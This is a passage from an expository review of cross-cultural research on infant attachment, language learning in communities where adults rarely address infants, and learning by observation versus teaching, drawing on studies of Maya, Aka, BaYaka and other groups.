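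Most of these studies also measure mothers alone. If an infant has several carers, the mother's score may be a poor measure of the care the infant gets. Judi Mesman, a Leiden psychologist, has proposed measuring "received sensitivity", or how well the people around an infant respond to its signals, whoever they are. On that measure, an aunt or sister could make up for a busy mother.

### The dispute over sensitive responsiveness

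Anthropologists such as Lancy and LeVine have described communities whose mothers seldom talk to babies, smile at them or hold them face to face, and have concluded that sensitive responsiveness is a Western ideal. Mesman and colleagues reply that these critics are looking for the wrong behaviour. Ainsworth's description of a highly sensitive mother requires that she notice what her infant wants and usually provide it, and does not mention talking, smiling or face-to-face play. Later researchers added warmth and speech to their measures, which made a Western style of care part of the definition.

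Mesman and colleagues illustrate what sensitivity can look like elsewhere with videos that some of them had made for studies unrelated to attachment. In one, an Agta woman holds her seven-month-old niece on her lap. When the baby twists to look at passing children, the aunt turns her to face them, at first without speaking or looking at her. When the baby reaches for her mother, the aunt hands her over. In another, a Fulani mother in Mali is packing spices to sell. Each time her son fusses, she finds him something new to play with, and as he fusses harder she does more, until she nurses him. In a third, a frightened Mbendjele baby cries, and her three-year-old uncle looks up at once and takes her in his arms.

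Mesman and colleagues called for a truce between the two camps. Keller, Bard and colleagues, in *The Myth of Universal Sensitive Responsiveness* (2018), called on attachment theorists "to surrender". They argue that no part of Ainsworth's idea is universal, and that the warmth later researchers added to it isn't either:

- **Who leads.** Ainsworth's sensitive mother follows the infant. In many communities good carers direct the infant.
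- **Whose viewpoint comes first.** Many communities expect infants to learn what others want. Among the Mapuche of Chile, they say, carers don't take an infant's point of view because an infant is not yet a person.
- **Taking turns.** Infants in many places take part in several overlapping exchanges at once and not in a conversation between two.
- **Warmth.** People express it very differently, and the Beng of Ivory Coast routinely give babies enemas at bath time, knowing that this upsets them.

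Keller and colleagues add that being very responsive to one's own baby can be seen as a fault. In some Indian joint families, relatives urge a mother to be "judiciously neglectful" so that others will help care for the baby.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Mesman (2018) accepted much of this. She agreed that warmth does not belong in the definition of sensitivity, that sensitive care is not the same as good parenting, and that her video descriptions illustrate but do not prove universality. She wrote that the only real disagreement was over how flexibly to interpret the construct.

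Some of the dispute is about definitions. Keller and colleagues include warmth in sensitivity because most current instruments do, and Mesman would take it out. They also disagree about what makes a response "appropriate". Mesman judges a response by whether it gives infants what they are signalling for. Keller and colleagues think any such judgement brings in Western standards, and that if sensitivity means only meeting an infant's needs, it covers all care and can't be used to distinguish good care from bad. Mesman replies that a carer can feed a baby by offering the next bite when the baby is ready and stopping when it has had enough, or can ignore both signals, so care in a society could still be insensitive under the looser definition.

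Other disagreements are factual, and Mesman's reply underplays this. Mesman and colleagues say that carers everywhere try to soothe distressed infants. Keller and colleagues say that Nso carers attend to babies of three or four months when they cry, but scold, command or shame them to make them stop, and do not mean to soothe them. Mesman replies that harsh and sensitive moments occur in the same families. An observer could find out how often each happens by recording a few hundred bouts of crying among the Nso and noting whether the carer scolded, held or nursed the baby and how soon the baby settled. The two sides also disagree about whether ideals are a good guide to behaviour. Much of Keller and colleagues' case rests on what communities think good carers should do, while Mesman argues that people respond to infants largely by intuition and often depart from their ideals.

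Neither paper settles these questions. Mesman and colleagues had only 30 minutes of Mbendjele film, and nobody knows how typical the scenes were. Keller and colleagues show that many communities don't prize Ainsworth's style of care, but not that carers in any community ordinarily ignore infants' signals. *Cultural considerations in the assessment of sensitivity in low-income caregivers in Ethiopia* gives Mesman some support. It reports that the sensitivity of care varied with the carer's task, and argues that Ainsworth's original scale is well suited to other cultures because it prescribes no particular behaviour.

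The newest evidence supports parts of both positions. Vreden and colleagues filmed 82 mothers and infants at three and six months, in farming villages in western Uganda and in and around York, England, and analysed 607 episodes of distress. British mothers responded faster and were more likely to speak to the infant. Ugandan mothers more often made no active response, but their infants settled sooner once the mothers did respond. In both groups, infants took longer to recover when their mothers responded more slowly. Mothers in both places were equally likely to pick the infant up or hold it closer, although African care is commonly thought to be more physical.

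Promptness therefore seems to help in both places, as attachment theory predicts, but infants settled faster in the group whose mothers were slower to respond. Vreden and colleagues usually couldn't tell why an infant was crying, so they did not judge whether responses were appropriate, which is the disputed part of the definition. They also did not measure attachment, and they analysed only what mothers did, although Ugandan mothers often had other carers nearby.

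### Whether security leads to competence

Attachment theorists expect secure infants to get on better with other people and learn more readily, because they explore with confidence and expect others to respond. Most of the evidence is American, and recent work has made it look weaker. *The predictive validity of the strange situation procedure* reanalyzes two of the best-known American studies, which followed children for many years after the Strange Situation. The researchers preregistered their analyses and combined reports from teachers, mothers and the children. In the Minnesota study, the links between infant security and later social and emotional outcomes were similar to those in recent meta-analyses or slightly weaker. In the other, a study of early child care, the links were weaker still.

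Small studies elsewhere raise a different problem: a child's relationship with the mother may not be the one that matters most for a given outcome. David Oppenheim and colleagues followed kibbutz infants for four years and found that security with the professional carer predicted empathy and independence in kindergarten, while security with the mother did not. Among the Gusii, Kermoian and Leiderman found that security with the mother was associated with better nutrition, and security with the other carer with better scores on a test of mental development. Both findings need replicating because the samples were small. They fit the idea that children learn different things from different people, but the link with nutrition may also arise because healthy, well-fed infants are easier to comfort.

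### How the four claims stand

Infants everywhere very probably form attachments if they have regular carers, though some children in institutions have none. Infants with many carers, such as Aka infants, still prefer particular people. The evidence does not support the idea that an infant must attach to only one person, or that this person must be the mother.

Secure attachment is the most common pattern in nearly every population where researchers have used the Strange Situation, including the Gusii and the Dogon. But fewer than half of the kibbutz infants who slept in a children's house were secure with their mothers, so the pattern is not universal. Researchers have not shown that it holds for hunter-gatherers or for peoples like the Nso who teach infants to hide distress, and the Strange Situation may be a poor way to test this in those groups.

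The claim that sensitive care produces secure attachment holds to a modest degree in the West, and a handful of studies elsewhere suggest the same. It is most credible when sensitivity means responding to an infant's signals in whatever style is local, and when researchers count everyone who responds. It is not credible if sensitivity means a mother who chats, smiles and lets her baby lead.

*Security leads to competence.* This claim has the weakest support of the four. The links between security and competence are small even in the United States, and hardly anyone has looked for them in small-scale societies. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as competence, because a child whom an American kindergarten teacher rates as confident and expressive might strike Nso parents as badly brought up.

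## How children learn to talk where adults rarely speak to infants

Language is an easier outcome to judge than confidence or empathy, because parents everywhere expect their children to learn to speak and nearly all children do. Many psychologists think children need infant-directed speech, meaning talk addressed to them rather than overheard, to learn to speak. Anthropologists have long reported that in some communities adults say very little to babies. If these reports are right, infants either need much less infant-directed speech than those psychologists think or can learn from talk they overhear.

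### Who adapts to whom

In 1984 the anthropologists Elinor Ochs and Bambi Schieffelin compared how three societies bring children into conversation. White middle-class American mothers treated even newborns as partners and did most of the adapting themselves. They asked a baby questions, answered for it and kept their own sentences short. When a toddler said something unclear, they guessed at the meaning and offered a fuller version, so "cookie" became "You want a cookie?"

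The Kaluli of Papua New Guinea, whom Schieffelin studied, thought babies had no understanding. Mothers greeted them by name but said little else to them. A mother might turn her baby to face an older child and speak for the baby in a high voice, and the older child would reply as though the baby had spoken. Once a child could say the words for "mother" and "breast", adults began telling it what to say to other people. They disapproved of baby talk because they thought children needed to hear words spoken properly. They also rarely guessed at what a child meant, because they thought nobody could know what was in another person's mind.

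In the Samoan village where Ochs worked, lower-ranking speakers had to adapt to higher-ranking ones. Adults talked about infants more than to them, and started giving them orders once they could crawl. A toddler who said something unclear to a higher-ranking adult had to repeat it or give up. Children learned about rank as they learned grammar. Martha Platt, who worked with Ochs, found that Samoan toddlers used the verb for "give" or "bring" before the verb for "come", although "come" has a simpler meaning and adults said it to them constantly. Higher-ranking people tell lower-ranking people to come, so a small child has almost nobody to say it to.

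Ochs and Schieffelin called this process language socialization, in which children learn to use language and, by using it, learn how to behave towards other people. They reported that children in all three societies became competent speakers in the ordinary way. They based this on close records of a few families in each place and did not measure how many words the children knew.

The Gusii mothers LeVine studied answered crying but ignored babbling, and they said little to their babies because they wanted to keep them calm. When a baby became excited, its mother tended to look away, whereas American mothers joined in the excitement. Gusii mothers responded mostly by holding and touching, and some thought it silly to talk to a baby who couldn't answer. They expected children to learn to talk later from older brothers and sisters. Schooling seems to change such habits. In a Mexican city, LeVine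 and his colleagues found that mothers who had spent longer at school talked to their infants more.

### Counting the talk

A mother may talk to her baby more, or less, when a visitor is present. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) used wearable recorders and cameras to follow ten children through a day at home with no researcher present. The Tseltal farm in the highlands of southern Mexico, and mothers carry young babies on their backs for most of the day. The team transcribed an hour from each child's recording, and each minute of sound took about 50 minutes to transcribe.

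In randomly chosen clips, people spoke to the child for an average of 3.6 minutes an hour, about a third of the North American figure, and to one another for 21 minutes. Some children were spoken to for less than one minute an hour, and others for more than six. The talk came in bursts, reaching about 13 minutes an hour in the liveliest exchanges, which the researchers found by listening to the whole recording.

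The Tseltal children still seemed to start talking on the usual schedule. Western infants typically say their first words at about a year and combine words soon after 18 months. All five Tseltal children aged 14 months or more were already combining words. But a study of only ten children, each of a different age, could have missed a delay of two or three months in the average child.

At 3.6 minutes an hour, a Tseltal child is spoken to for 36 minutes in a ten-hour waking day and for more than 200 hours in a year. American children hear far more speech addressed to them, but this is still a good deal.

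The Tsimane of Bolivia seem to talk to infants even less. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) uses anthropologists' records of all daily activities, so people were not changing their behavior for a language researcher. Observers visited clusters of households and noted every half hour what each person was doing. Someone was talking to a baby under one in only 18 of 1,546 observations, or about 0.7 minutes an hour. The figure stayed below one minute an hour until children were four, while other people present at the same times were spoken to for about four minutes an hour. Children between eight and eleven were spoken to about as much as anyone else.

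These figures are probably too low, because the observers counted only one-to-one speech and could miss a brief remark between observations. Casillas and colleagues cite an estimate from day-long recordings of up to 4.8 minutes an hour for Tsimane children under three. Since two methods can produce such different figures for the same people, comparing figures from two societies is risky unless the researchers used the same method in both.

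One team did. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012), in *Language input and acquisition in a Mayan village*, filmed children at home in a Yucatec Maya village in Mexico and in Chicago. They counted utterances per hour:

| Place and child's age | Addressed to the child | Addressed to others |
|---|---|---|
| Maya village, 13 months | 55 | 220 |
| Chicago, 14 months | 605 | 341 |
| Maya village, 24 months | 228 | 262 |
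| Chicago, 23 months | 652 | 475 |
| Maya village, 33 months | 209 | 142 |
| Chicago, 30 months | 970 | 631 |

The Chicago children heard more speech than the Maya children, both addressed to them and overheard. So although overheard talk made up most of what the youngest Maya children heard, they did not overhear more than the Chicago children did. At 13 months, other children produced roughly 65% of the speech addressed to a Maya child, compared with about 1% in Chicago. Research that recorded only mothers would have missed most of the speech addressed to these Maya toddlers. Bulgarelli (2026), in *Beyond adult speech*, argues that theories of language development should take speech from other children into account. Maya peoples differ in this, though, and adults produced about 80% of the speech addressed to the Tseltal children.

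Small-scale societies differ in how often adults vocalize to infants. Cristia and colleagues also review observations from the 1970s, in which researchers noted every five seconds whether anyone was vocalizing to the infant. !Kung carers did so in 10% of the intervals, at least as often as working-class mothers in Boston, while middle-class Boston mothers did so in 15%. The !Kung figure may include people other than the mother, which would make it look higher. Still, the !Kung observations are a good reason not to treat the Tseltal or Tsimane pattern as the ancestral one.

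### What Tseltal infants understand

Infants understand words for months before they say their first. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested 21 Tseltal infants aged five to fifteen months who were not yet walking. Each infant sat on its mother's lap in a felt tent, facing two screens that showed, for example, a baby and some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed and repeated aloud a sentence she heard through headphones, which named one of the pictures, while a camera recorded where the infant looked. An infant who knows the words should look at the corn more when its mother says "corn" than when she says "baby". Comparing the two trials also controls for any preference for one of the pictures.

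The infants passed the test for all eight pairs of nouns, which were mostly names of foods, animals and familiar objects. On average, 17 of the 21 looked more at the named picture. They scored in the same range as American infants in similar tests. But they could have learned these nouns from the few remarks people addressed to them.

The second experiment used Tseltal greetings, which adults say loudly to each other. The terms depend on the sex and age of the person greeted, and none exists for infants, so nobody says them to a baby. Infants saw an older woman beside a young man, or an older man beside a young woman, while their mother said the greeting for one of them. Eleven of the 15 infants with enough data looked more at the matching face, but their average score narrowly missed statistical significance.

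Another analysis, which compared where infants looked before and after the greeting, gave a clearly positive result. However, it counted looking in slices of 20 milliseconds, and an infant who is looking at a face in one slice will almost always still be looking at it in the next. Treating the slices as separate evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. The faces in each pair also differed in sex and age, so an infant who knew only that one greeting was for women could have passed. The experiment is still the most direct evidence that infants learn word meanings by overhearing in daily life, and someone should repeat it with many more infants.

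Laboratory experiments had already shown that American toddlers can learn words this way. *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output* cites one in which children as young as 16 months did so. But Foushee and Srinivasan point out that the adults in such experiments usually repeated and stressed a single new word, with little to distract the child. Ordinary talk between adults is much harder to follow.

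### The case for talking to children

Weisleder and Fernald (2013), in *Talking to children matters*, recorded 29 Spanish-learning 19-month-olds from mostly poor families in the United States. Listeners sorted each five-minute stretch of the day by whether adults were mainly talking to the child or to others. Over a ten-hour day, adults spoke more than 12,000 words to one child and 670 to another.

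The children who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies at 24 months, as reported by their parents, with a correlation of 0.57. They also recognized familiar words faster, which partly accounted for their larger vocabularies. The correlation between overheard speech and vocabulary was 0.25, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against an effect of overhearing, because with 29 children the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.6.

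Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow's results are harder to reconcile with learning by overhearing, because they come from a Maya village. The variety of words that people, particularly adults, said to children at 24 months predicted the children's vocabulary at 35 months, but the amount of speech the children overheard did not. The study included fewer than ten Maya children, so this result also needs repeating.

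Correlations like these could arise even if talking to children had no effect. Children who are quick with words may attract more conversation, and talkative parents may pass on genes that help with language. Weisleder and Fernald partly addressed the first possibility by controlling for how much the children already vocalized at 19 months, which reduced the correlation only to 0.51. They could not rule out the genetic explanation.

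In the largest study of children's language environments, *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (2023), Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues used software to analyse more than 2,500 day-long recordings of children aged two months to four years, including children in farming and foraging communities. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech. Each additional 100 adult vocalizations an hour went with 27 more from the child, according to Medical Xpress' *Study analyzes what babies hear, say on six continents* (2023). The mother's education made no detectable difference. The study doesn't settle how children learn to talk where adults rarely speak to infants.

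But the software did not separate speech to the child from speech the child overheard, so the result is compatible with either view. It also measured how much sound children made, which is a poor guide to how many words they knew. Bergelson herself called the method "coarse-grained", according to Neuroscience News' *New Insights Into Early Childhood Language Learning*.

### How both findings can hold

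Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing when children start talking with how many words they know later. Two children may both say their first word at about twelve months, yet one may know several times as many words as the other at two. Starting to talk seems to require rather little, so children can do it under very different conditions. Vocabulary keeps growing with experience, and a word addressed to a child usually concerns something the child is already paying attention to. The American correlations therefore suggest what helps some children get ahead of others, but they cannot show how much talk a child needs to start talking.

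The tests may also underrate children who seldom talk one-to-one with adults. Some researchers ask a child to point to the right picture, and others ask parents to tick off the words their child knows. Foushee and Srinivasan argue that the pointing task may feel strange to a child who rarely deals with adults in this way, and that parents who don't encourage a child to speak have fewer chances to discover what the child knows. These problems are a reason to distrust comparisons between Chicago and a Maya village, but they don't easily explain why, within the Maya village, the children who heard more varied speech from adults did better.

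Children also overhear speech under different conditions. A Tseltal infant on its mother's back hears her conversations at close range and can often see whom she is talking to, while an American toddler may be across the room playing with toys. Children may also learn whose talk is worth their attention. Shneidman told Scientific American that, in her preliminary data, American children remembered information better when someone addressed it to them, whereas Maya children remembered both what was said to them and what they overheard. Paying attention to what other people do also helps children learn practical skills.

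Researchers who work with the Tseltal disagree about how much children learn from overhearing. Foushee and Srinivasan think infants learn a good part of their early words this way. Casillas and colleagues doubt that it is the main route, because older children in their recordings heard less talk between others and because several people talking at once are hard to follow. They suggest that children learn from short bursts of conversation at predictable times, such as morning meals, and, more speculatively, that naps may help them consolidate what they have heard. Foushee and Srinivasan made day-long recordings of 18 of the infants they studied, which researchers could use to check whether infants who overhear more also recognize more words.

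### What a child needs in order to talk

To learn a language, a child needs other people who use one it can perceive. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign often invent gestures with some of the structure of language, as Susan Goldin-Meadow has shown, but they don't develop a full language on their own.

Children probably need some interaction too. In every community in these recordings, people speak to small children at least sometimes. Elmlinger, Goldstein and Casillas (2022), in *Immature vocalizations simplify the speech of Tseltal Mayan and US caregivers*, found that Tseltal mothers answered about a fifth of their children's sounds within two seconds, compared with about 41% for American mothers in a laboratory playroom. In both groups, the mothers' replies were shorter than their other remarks to the child and more often a single word. The settings and the children's ages differed,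 so the gap between the groups is uncertain, but infants sometimes get a simple answer when they make a sound, even in a village where adults seldom start conversations with them.

A 2003 experiment by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues also suggests that hearing speech from live people helps infants learn. American nine-month-olds learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from speakers who played with them in person, but not from video of the same speakers. This doesn't show that the speech must be addressed to the infant, because the speech a Tseltal baby overhears all day also comes from live people.

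Children can evidently learn to talk without much of what American parents provide. The mother doesn't have to be the main speaker, and adults don't have to treat a newborn as a conversational partner, quiz the child on the names of things or use a special voice. Elmlinger and colleagues note that Western listeners can't reliably tell Tseltal speech to infants from Tseltal speech to adults. More conversation probably still gives a child a larger vocabulary, which matters more if the child will go to a school that rewards it.

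Some of these communities are changing, sometimes in unexpected ways. *Changing language input following market integration in a Yucatec Mayan community* compared two groups of infants as their villages gained better access to cities, schools and paid work. Infants in the later group were spoken to less, and mostly in Spanish. The talk they overheard was still mostly in Maya, and their carers wanted them to learn both languages. How well these children come to speak Maya should show how much of a language a child can learn mainly by overhearing it.

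## Learning by watching and helping, and being taught

A child who learns words by overhearing conversations might also learn practical skills by watching people work, without a lesson. The psychologist Barbara Rogoff encountered this idea in the 1970s in San Pedro, a Maya town in Guatemala. Girls there wove complicated cloth on a backstrap loom, which the weaver keeps taut by leaning against a strap. In UC Santa Cruz's *Learning through participation*, Rogoff recalls that when she asked mothers how they taught their daughters to weave, they answered, "I don't teach them, they learn."

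### Weaving at home and in a class

Rogoff (2014) calls this way of learning LOPI, from the title of her paper, *Learning by Observing and Pitching In to Family and Community Endeavors*. She contrasts it with what she calls Assembly-Line Instruction, in which adults try to control children's attention, motivation and behaviour in settings removed from productive work. She says American school administrators adopted this approach about a century ago, when immigration and compulsory schooling filled their classrooms, and openly modelled it on factories.

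She describes each approach by seven features. For example, a girl who learned weaving at home would learn it differently from a girl whose class followed the assembly-line model in every respect.

| Feature | At home | In the class |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | She spends her days among women who weave, and helps as soon as she can | She sits with children her own age, away from anyone who weaves for a living |
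| Motive | She wants to be useful to her family | She wants a good mark |
| Who leads | She and her mother adjust to each other, and either may take the initiative | The teacher sets the task and the pace |
| What she learns | To take a growing part in the family's work, which includes consideration for others as well as technique | A list of separate skills |
| Attention | She watches closely, before and while she helps, and gets an occasional pointer | She attends to what the teacher tells her to attend to |
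| Communication | Gestures and a few words about the cloth in front of them, and sometimes a story | Explanations, and questions whose answers the teacher already knows |
| Assessment | The cloth comes out well or badly, and the family considers whether it gave her the right help | A test ranks her against the others |

Almost nobody learns only by watching and helping or only by being taught. Rogoff says that children everywhere learn their first language by joining in, that graduate students learn research partly that way, and that some schools use this approach too. She claims that Learning by Observing and Pitching In (LOPI) is especially common in Indigenous communities of the Americas.

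In a study published in 1993, Rogoff's team interviewed mothers in Salt Lake City, the Maya town of San Pedro, a tribal community in northern India and a middle-class community in Turkey, and asked them to help their toddlers work unfamiliar objects such as a jumping-jack puppet. The mothers in Salt Lake City and Turkey often gave something like a lesson, feigning excitement and asking questions such as where the puppet's hat was. The Maya mothers kept their hands ready to help while they carried on with the interview, and the mothers in India behaved much the same way.

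These habits can be hard to drop. When researchers asked two experienced European American teachers to guide children through folding an origami figure without "teaching" them, the teachers kept trying to manage the children's attention and behaviour. Two research assistants of Mexican heritage followed the children's pace instead. With only four adults, the difference could easily be due to personality.

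Rogoff's comparison is a little unfair to schools, because she describes LOPI largely by what its participants hope for and Assembly-Line Instruction largely by its faults. In practice, a girl may weave because her family needs the money, and many village children do chores because their parents insist. Rogoff also argues that the seven features depend on one another, since a child can't pitch in without being present and can't do it well without having watched. That is plausible, but this dependence makes it hard to tell which features matter. Researchers have tested one feature, attention, fairly directly.

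### Watching someone else's lesson

In 2009 Maricela Correa-Chávez and Rogoff published an experiment on third-party attention, meaning attention to an interaction that is not directed at oneself. They worked with pairs of siblings aged five to eleven. A research assistant showed one child how to make a toy, such as a foam mouse, while the other waited at a nearby table with a wooden block with a crank, chosen as a dull distraction. The waiting child expected to make a different toy later and had no reason to think they would need to know how to make the first one. A week later the assistant invited that child to make the first toy. Whenever the child got stuck, the assistant gave a small hint, then a larger one, then showed part of the step, and finally did the whole step. The less help a child needed, the more the child had presumably learned by watching.

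The researchers compared three groups of 40 children: traditional Maya children, whose mothers averaged about two years of school; Maya children whose mothers averaged about 12 years; and European American children, whose mothers averaged nearly 17. According to WHYY's *A lost secret* (2018), a republished NPR report, the traditional Maya children paid sustained attention about two-thirds of the time and the European American children half as often. The Maya children whose mothers had more schooling fell in between. A week later, the traditional Maya children also needed less help than the other two groups.

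Mothers' schooling goes along with jobs outside the home, smaller families and much else, and the experiment can't separate their effects, so it doesn't establish that schooling weakens children's powers of observation. It also measured what children chose to watch, not what they were able to watch. The neuroscientist Mike Esterman told NPR that college students' sustained attention improved by more than 50% when he promised that they could leave sooner if they did well. American children may have learned that an adult who wants them to know something will tell them.

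Two studies of Mexican-heritage children in the United States found that those whose mothers had less schooling paid more attention and needed less help. In a Chilean replication, *Attention Paid by Children of Rural Mapuche, Urban Mapuche and Non-Indigenous Chilean Backgrounds*, Muñoz and Alonqueo (2024) tested 102 children aged nine to eleven, using pairs of friends in place of siblings. Rural Mapuche children paid sustained attention 23% of the time, compared with about 14% for urban Mapuche children and 15% for non-Indigenous ones. But the three groups needed about the same amount of help a week later.

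Across all the Chilean children, those who watched more needed less help, but the correlation was only −0.28, so watching accounted for about 8% of the variation in how much help they needed. Watching seemed to help with the mouse but hardly at all with an origami frog. The mouse's materials give some clue to the next step, while it is hard to tell from a folded frog how it was made. Watching may therefore be a better way to learn some tasks than others, even for children who are used to learning that way.

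The schooling gap was also much smaller in Chile than in Guatemala, since rural Mapuche mothers had nearly ten years of schooling. A better test of what schooling does would follow the same families as their circumstances change, as one team has done. *Third-Party Attention Across Generations of Guatemalan Mayan Children*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, compares children aged three to six from 22 extended Maya families with their relatives of the same age 30 years earlier. In both periods, the researchers filmed a home visit in which the mother helped a toddler with nine unfamiliar objects while the older child was nearby with no instructions. They then recorded what the older child was attending to in each five-second interval.

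In the meantime, schooling in the town had increased and families had become smaller. A companion abstract, *Change in Third-Party Attention Across Generations of Guatemalan Mayan Families*, reports that the children's attention to what others were doing fell from 61% to 52% of the time, while the time they spent on their own activities rose from 21% to 31%. The fall is at the edge of statistical significance, and today's Maya children still watch others far more than the European American children in the earlier research did. Family collaboration changed more. The mother and both children were engaged together almost all the time thirty years ago, compared with about half the time now. So the habit of watching has mostly persisted despite a big change in how these families live. The researchers didn't test whether the children learned anything from what they watched.

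### What counts as teaching

The Maya mothers said that they didn't teach, and many anthropologists have taken such statements at face value. Margaret Mead distinguished "learning cultures", in which the learner takes the initiative, from "teaching cultures", in which the teacher decides what to pass on. Lancy went further in a 2010 article, writing that teaching "has largely been superfluous" in passing on culture throughout history. He thinks adults in villages rarely instruct children, and when they do, it is mostly to make them behave properly.

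The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra hold nearly the opposite view. They point out that a child often can't tell what a tool is for, or which parts of an action matter, by watching alone. They propose that humans evolved a way to solve this problem, which they call natural pedagogy. An adult signals that a lesson is coming by making eye contact, saying the infant's name or using a special tone of voice, and the infant assumes that what follows is true of other objects and other people too. If they are right, adults and infants in every culture are ready to teach and learn this way.

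Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, argue that the two sides have been using the word differently. Suppose that an Aka mother in the Congo Basin hands her one-year-old a knife and watches what the child does with it. Whether she is teaching depends on whose definition one uses:

| Definition | What counts as teaching | Is the Aka mother teaching? |
|---|---|---|
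| Lancy | Instruction that dedicated adults fit to the pupil's stage of development | No |
| Strauss and Ziv, psychologists | Acting on purpose to increase the knowledge of someone who lacks it | Yes, if she means the child to learn |
| Caro and Hauser, biologists | Changing one's behaviour only when a novice is present, for no immediate gain, so that the novice learns faster | Only if the child does learn faster |
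| Hewlett and Roulette | Changing one's behaviour to help another learn | Yes |

Caro and Hauser's definition doesn't require the teacher to understand anything about the pupil's mind, so some animals meet it. Adult meerkats bring their youngest pups dead scorpions, then move on to live ones without stings and finally to intact ones as the pups grow. The anthropologist Michelle Kline, whose work in Fiji showed how much a definition based on classroom teaching can miss, proposed in 2015 that researchers sort teaching into kinds instead of asking about it in general. Her kinds are letting a learner stay close, giving it chances to practise, drawing its attention, responding to its efforts, and instructing it directly.

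Under definitions this broad, teaching is almost certainly universal, because nobody expects to find a society whose adults never adjust anything they do for a child's benefit. But Lancy also claimed that teaching is rare in anthropologists' and historians' accounts even if it means only deliberate demonstration. Researchers can check this factual claim by watching adults with children.

### Ten hours with Aka infants

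Hewlett filmed ten Aka infants aged 12 to 14 months for an hour each, and he and Roulette coded every moment when somebody seemed to change their behaviour to help the infant gain a skill or knowledge. They sent films to Gergely to check that they were identifying natural pedagogy the same way his laboratory did.

They counted 169 acts of teaching in ten hours. These included 41 cases of natural pedagogy and 30 demonstrations, such as how to chop with a knife or dig for roots. Nearly half of the teaching episodes lasted less than three seconds, which may be why observers who record many kinds of behaviour at once have missed them. Adults pointed, touched the infant or moved its arms. They explained something in words only six times, and nobody used a special voice for babies.

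Many people wouldn't call all 169 acts teaching, since about a third were corrections, errands or moving an infant away from trouble, such as a hot pot. The 30 demonstrations are more clearly teaching. They happened about three times an hour, which is evidence against the view that deliberate demonstration is rare, at least for infants of this age.

Hewlett probably recorded more teaching than usual because he filmed mostly in the early morning and late afternoon, when adults were resting in camp and had time for a baby. The researchers also didn't measure whether the infants learned, so the films don't show that these acts would meet Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching. Infants copied the adult straight away in about 40% of the cases of natural pedagogy. Those who received more of it also imitated more, but there were only ten infants, and an infant who copies eagerly may prompt adults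 to demonstrate more.

Even in these hours the infants spent more time practising than being taught, 9.3 minutes an hour compared with 3.8. Other research that Hewlett and Roulette cite suggests that teaching falls to two or three episodes a day as children grow older. This may explain much of the disagreement, because ethnographers who write about learning to hunt or farm mostly watch older children, while Gergely and Csibra study babies.

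The Aka films show that adults in one hunter-gatherer society use some of the signals that Gergely and Csibra's theory describes, though not the special voice. They don't support the other half of the theory, that infants are born expecting to learn from those signals. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) concludes that the evidence for that half is unsound. For example, infants attend to eye contact, but they don't consistently prefer a face looking at them to one looking away.

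### What people put into words

Both sides agree more than they seem to about what children can't learn by watching. A girl can see how her mother passes the thread, but not that a certain man is her mother's cousin and that she must address him with respect. Prohibitions are hard to observe for a different reason. If everyone obeys a rule against eating some animal, a child sees only people eating other things and can't tell whether the animal is forbidden or just disliked.

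Adults tend to teach outright what children cannot easily learn by watching. The anthropologists Karen Watson-Gegeo and David Gegeo described Kwara'ae carers in the Solomon Islands who had toddlers repeat kin terms and polite phrases after them, line by line. Kaluli adults also told small children what to say. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* (2019) reports that people used teaching for abstract information, while children learned by observing and imitating when they could see what to do. In 2025 Zachary Garfield and Sheina Lew-Levy found that, across 23 egalitarian hunter-gatherer societies, teaching was associated with knowledge that is hard to infer by watching.

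Adults can teach by telling children what to do without explaining it. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017) describes Adam Boyette's comparison of the Aka with the neighbouring Ngandu farmers, in which commands were the most common form of teaching in both groups. Ngandu adults mostly commanded children to do work, while Aka commands covered many kinds of skill. Direct instruction occurred in both groups but was much more common among the Ngandu.

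One-year-olds learn even rules mostly without words. When an Aka infant hit someone or took too much food, people made irritated noises or moved the infant away. In Hewlett's films, mothers did most of the showing, such as how to use a knife, but other adults and older children did most of this correcting.

### What parents expect, and what children teach

Parents' views also help test whether teaching is a Western idea. Xu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures*, asked 303 parents what children should learn from adults and from other children, and how. The parents were BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers who share a village in the Republic of the Congo, Scots from Tayside, and Chinese Americans around Seattle. In all four groups, parents mostly thought children should learn from adults by watching, imitating and being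 taught, and with other children by playing and doing things together.

BaYaka parents stressed observation, and one said that "without eyes we cannot learn". But they also spoke of parents teaching children to cook, draw water and swim, so the idea of teaching a practical skill is evidently familiar to them. The Aka, a closely related people, have no general word for teaching, but they have a word, *mateya*, for advice that a child is free to ignore.

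The groups differed more over what children should learn. BaYaka and Bandongo parents mostly listed tasks, such as fishing and housework. Scots and Chinese Americans listed qualities, such as kindness and cooperation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Congolese parents may not have listed cooperation because they expect children to absorb it by working and sharing food with others. The answers are limited as evidence because people were describing what ought to happen, and asking what children should learn "from adults" invites answers about teaching.

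Children also teach one another. Bandongo parents often named reading and writing among the things to learn from other children. Lew-Levy and colleagues followed Hadza and BaYaka children aged three to eighteen and reported in 2020 that other children taught them foraging skills more often than adults did. Some of Hewlett's films show two- and three-year-olds using natural pedagogy with infants.

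Children elsewhere start teaching about as early. Moll, Qiu and colleagues (2025) call teaching a human universal in *Children's teaching*, an introduction to a set of new studies, but they define it broadly enough to include a family making sense of the day over dinner. One of the studies compared how three- to seven-year-olds from American, Westernized Chinese and traditional Chinese preschools taught. Children from the American and Westernized Chinese preschools explained more in words and responded more to the learner's particular mistakes than children from the traditional ones. Even if teaching is universal, children seem to pick up their way of teaching from the people who teach them.

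Young children also seem to give special weight to what adults have shown them. In another of the studies, children learned some uses of an object from an adult and discovered others for themselves. Two-year-olds preferred to show a newcomer the uses the adult had taught them, while five-year-olds showed both kinds equally often.

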